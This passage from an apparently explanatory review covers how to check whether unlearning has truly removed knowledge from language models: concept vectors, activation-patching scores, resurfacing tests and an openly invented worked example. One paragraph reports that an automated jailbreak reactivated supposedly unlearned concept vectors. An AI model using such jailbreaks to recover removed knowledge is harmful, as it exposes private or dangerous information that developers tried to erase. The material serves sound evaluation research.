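Gradient difference and DPO, which train the model's outputs, greatly changed its answers but left about 199 of the concept vector's top 200 tokens in place. MEMIT, which rewrites feed-forward matrices, changed the vectors more. Needle damages only the concept vector. It disrupted answers about the target concept less than the other methods did, presumably because other parameters also hold the knowledge, but it left answers about other concepts almost intact.

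The intact vectors could still become active. On ten concepts, the average activation of the concept vector was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. An automatically generated jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's restrictions, raised it to 2.92 in the unlearned model, which is higher than the original model's average on ordinary questions.

Needle's selectivity is less impressive than it looks because step 3 kept only vectors whose damage affected the target and spared other concepts, and Needle then damaged those same vectors. The results show that such vectors exist and that common unlearning methods leave them intact, but they don't show that a developer could expect the same selectivity for an arbitrary concept.

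Hong's team considers unlearning thorough only if these vectors change. Unchanged vectors are a warning that the knowledge may remain, but it may remain even after they change, because attention blocks and other value vectors may hold it too. Many targets will also have no clear vector to inspect. The team acknowledges that rare knowledge, which probably includes most facts about private individuals, may be stored more subtly.

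### Patching the edited model into the original

Another internal check asks whether the original model can still recover the answer from the edited model's activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a clean model trained without the target data. For each layer $l$, they copy the clean model's residual stream into the original model at the positions that predict the answer, and record how far the answer's log-probability falls. Call this drop $c_l$. They repeat the test with the unlearned model and call the drop $u_l$. If unlearning erased the knowledge at that layer, the two drops should be about equal, and if the knowledge is intact, $u_l$ should be near zero. The score for one question simplifies to

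$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \min\bigl(\max(u_l,0),\,c_l\bigr)}{\sum_l c_l},$$

taken over the layers where $c_l$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means fully recoverable and 1 means erased to the level of the clean model.

The check can detect information that a fixed readout misses. Lee, Kim and Jo tested one unlearned model on a question whose answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens, which compares intermediate activations with the model's output vectors, indicated that 80 per cent of the knowledge had been erased. Patching gave a score of only 0.21. At layer 13, the unlearned model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.30, compared with 1.30 for the clean model's. Unlearning had probably changed the information into a form that the original model's later layers could still read but the logit lens couldn't.

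An average score can also hide which facts remain. After one model learned to answer "I don't know", it scored 0.62 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other type. A developer should therefore report the score for each type of question.

Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that a high score could replace repeated tests after further training, because the score changed little when they retrained models on the forgotten data. But the models' written answers recovered quickly during that retraining, so the score can't replace those tests without evidence that high-scoring models leak less.

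Requiring a clean model is a practical obstacle, since a developer who had one could usually deploy it instead. The average of $u_l$ alone doesn't require one, and it ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the measure that does, with a rank correlation of 0.994. However, no fixed value of this average means "erased".

An older approach tests restoration instead of removal. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) put activations or parameters from the original model back into the unlearned one and measured how much of the knowledge returned. This helps show which part of the model the edit acted on. In that study, unlearning had mainly changed how strongly late feed-forward neurons fired and had left their value vectors intact.

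### What published proposals omit

| Proposal | What it tests or requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Eswar and colleagues | Sufficiency, specificity, utility cost, replication across architectures | Necessity, resurfacing |
| Shi and colleagues | Sufficiency, necessity and minimality of circuits | Side effects, lasting removal |
| *The Dead Salmons* | A stated target, null controls, uncertainty, rival explanations | Side effects, lasting removal |
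| Hong and colleagues | Changes in concept vectors, answers, jailbreaks | Attention blocks, resurfacing |
| Lee, Kim and Jo | Information recoverable at each layer | Side effects, whether the right units were edited |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Precision on planted weights, answers, utility, resurfacing | A random region edited with the same loss |

Eswar's team argues that pruning and safety editing require sufficiency and specificity. That standard is reasonable for installing refusal, where one working set of rows is enough. Removing knowledge requires more, because any copy outside the chosen set can bring the knowledge back. The minimality test by Shi's team addresses the opposite error, selecting too many units. It checks whether removing a connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing one added at random, which helps find units a developer could leave alone.

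### An invented removal

Suppose a developer has to remove details about 100 people from a language model. An earlier checkpoint was not trained on these details, but it lacks later training that the developer needs. The developer uses integrated gradients to select 1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and retrains only those to remove the details. In a second edit, the developer retrains random neurons in the same layers. The developer stops each edit when the model's general abilities have fallen to 95 per cent of their original level. The figures below are invented.

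| Check | Listed units | Random units | Earlier checkpoint | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a probe's list | 0.04 | 0.005 | – | Little agreement |
| Overlap with a rerun on new examples | 0.71 | 0.005 | – | Fairly stable |
| Correct answers after zeroing (96% before) | 24% | 86–95% in 20 sets | – | Used and specific |
| Original questions after retraining | 2% | 3% | 1% | Pass |
| Reworded questions | 4% | 5% | 1% | Pass |
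| Multiple choice, four options | 27% | 28% | 25% | Pass |
| Other people's details retained | 94% | 93% | – | Pass |
| Probe for home region | 78% | 80% | 15% | Fail |
| Concept vectors for these people | None found | None found | – | No verdict |
| People leaked after further training | 61 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 4 of 100 | Fail |

Guessing explains about 4 of the 61 leaks, so the removal failed and the model still held details of more than half the people. A developer who ran only the output checks would have released the model.

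Zeroing the units listed by the attribution did far more damage than zeroing any of the 20 random sets, which supports the claim that the model uses the listed units. The model still answered 24 per cent of questions correctly after the zeroing, so the list is incomplete. In the removal, retraining the listed units had no detectable advantage over retraining random ones, because the difference of 3 leaks is well within the sampling error of about 7.

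Training against more rewordings would probably not help, because the edit already passes the rewording tests. The probe result suggests looking for where the home region first enters the residual stream, as Guo's team did for athletes' sports. The next resurfacing test should use different training data, so that the developer doesn't tune the edit to one test.

### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

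The best-supported threshold is a UDS score of 0.77, above which Lee, Kim and Jo suggest treating knowledge as erased. This threshold best separated 30 models trained with the target data from 30 trained without it. But all 60 models had about 1 billion parameters and learned facts about the same fictitious authors, so the threshold may not hold for larger models or real people. It is also hard to meet, since only two of eight unlearning methods exceeded it when the team chose each method's best settings without using UDS.

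Some reference points come from arithmetic, such as the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing among four options and the overlap expected between random lists. The minimum of about 20 random sets also comes from arithmetic, but it depends on a p-value threshold of 0.05, which is a convention.

Most of the other cut-offs are also conventions. Lee and colleagues chose to accept 95 per cent retention. Eswar's team allowed edited models to refuse up to 10 per cent of benign prompts and to reach a perplexity of 100, but had to raise the refusal limit to 20 per cent for one edit. Shilov chose cut-offs of 0.7 for necessity and 0.2 for sufficiency. None of these studies shows that removals that meet its cut-offs last longer than those that don't. Similarly, no study discussed here has found a level of Jaccard overlap that predicts successful removal. Reporting the whole curve, or results at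 several cut-offs, avoids relying on any one choice.

### Objections

Many of these controls need little compute. *The Dead Salmons* points out that shuffling labels or reinitialising one block requires no retraining, and that researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. Eswar's team made and tested all 70 of its edits in about six days on one graphics card. Planting knowledge and training a clean model take far more compute. A developer can do both on a smaller model, but the results are weaker evidence about the large one. If compute is limited, the resurfacing test is the one to keep, because it can overturn the result of every output check.

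Nobody has the true list of units for ordinary knowledge, so no attribution can be shown to include every unit that stores a concept. The claims in the first table can be tested without that list, because each one predicts the result of an experiment that could come out the other way. Planted knowledge adds a case with a known answer. Shilov's team used another substitute for the list, checking its scores against arithmetic neurons from an earlier study, and found 61 to 93 per cent of them. That result is encouraging, but it is still only agreement between two methods.

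The hardest objection to answer is that it doesn't matter which units the developer edited if the model no longer reveals the knowledge, has kept its other abilities and passes a resurfacing test. The evidence for this view is good. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, editing random vectors worked about as well as editing the ones that held the planted facts, and Guo's team got good results by training the whole model.

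The objection is right for a developer who claims only that the knowledge is gone. That developer needs thorough outcome tests but no theory of where the knowledge was. Location needs validation when a developer uses it as evidence, for example to justify running fewer tests because the edit hit the neurons that store the fact. It also needs validation when a developer uses an attribution method in the hope of a better removal. Comparison with the random edit at equal retention tests whether the method improves removal.

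Outcome tests also cover only the prompts and training data that someone thought to try. Hong's team found that asking in a less common language lowered the activation of concept vectors even in the original model, so the model may use partly different vectors in different languages. A developer who had tested only in English could test less common languages next.
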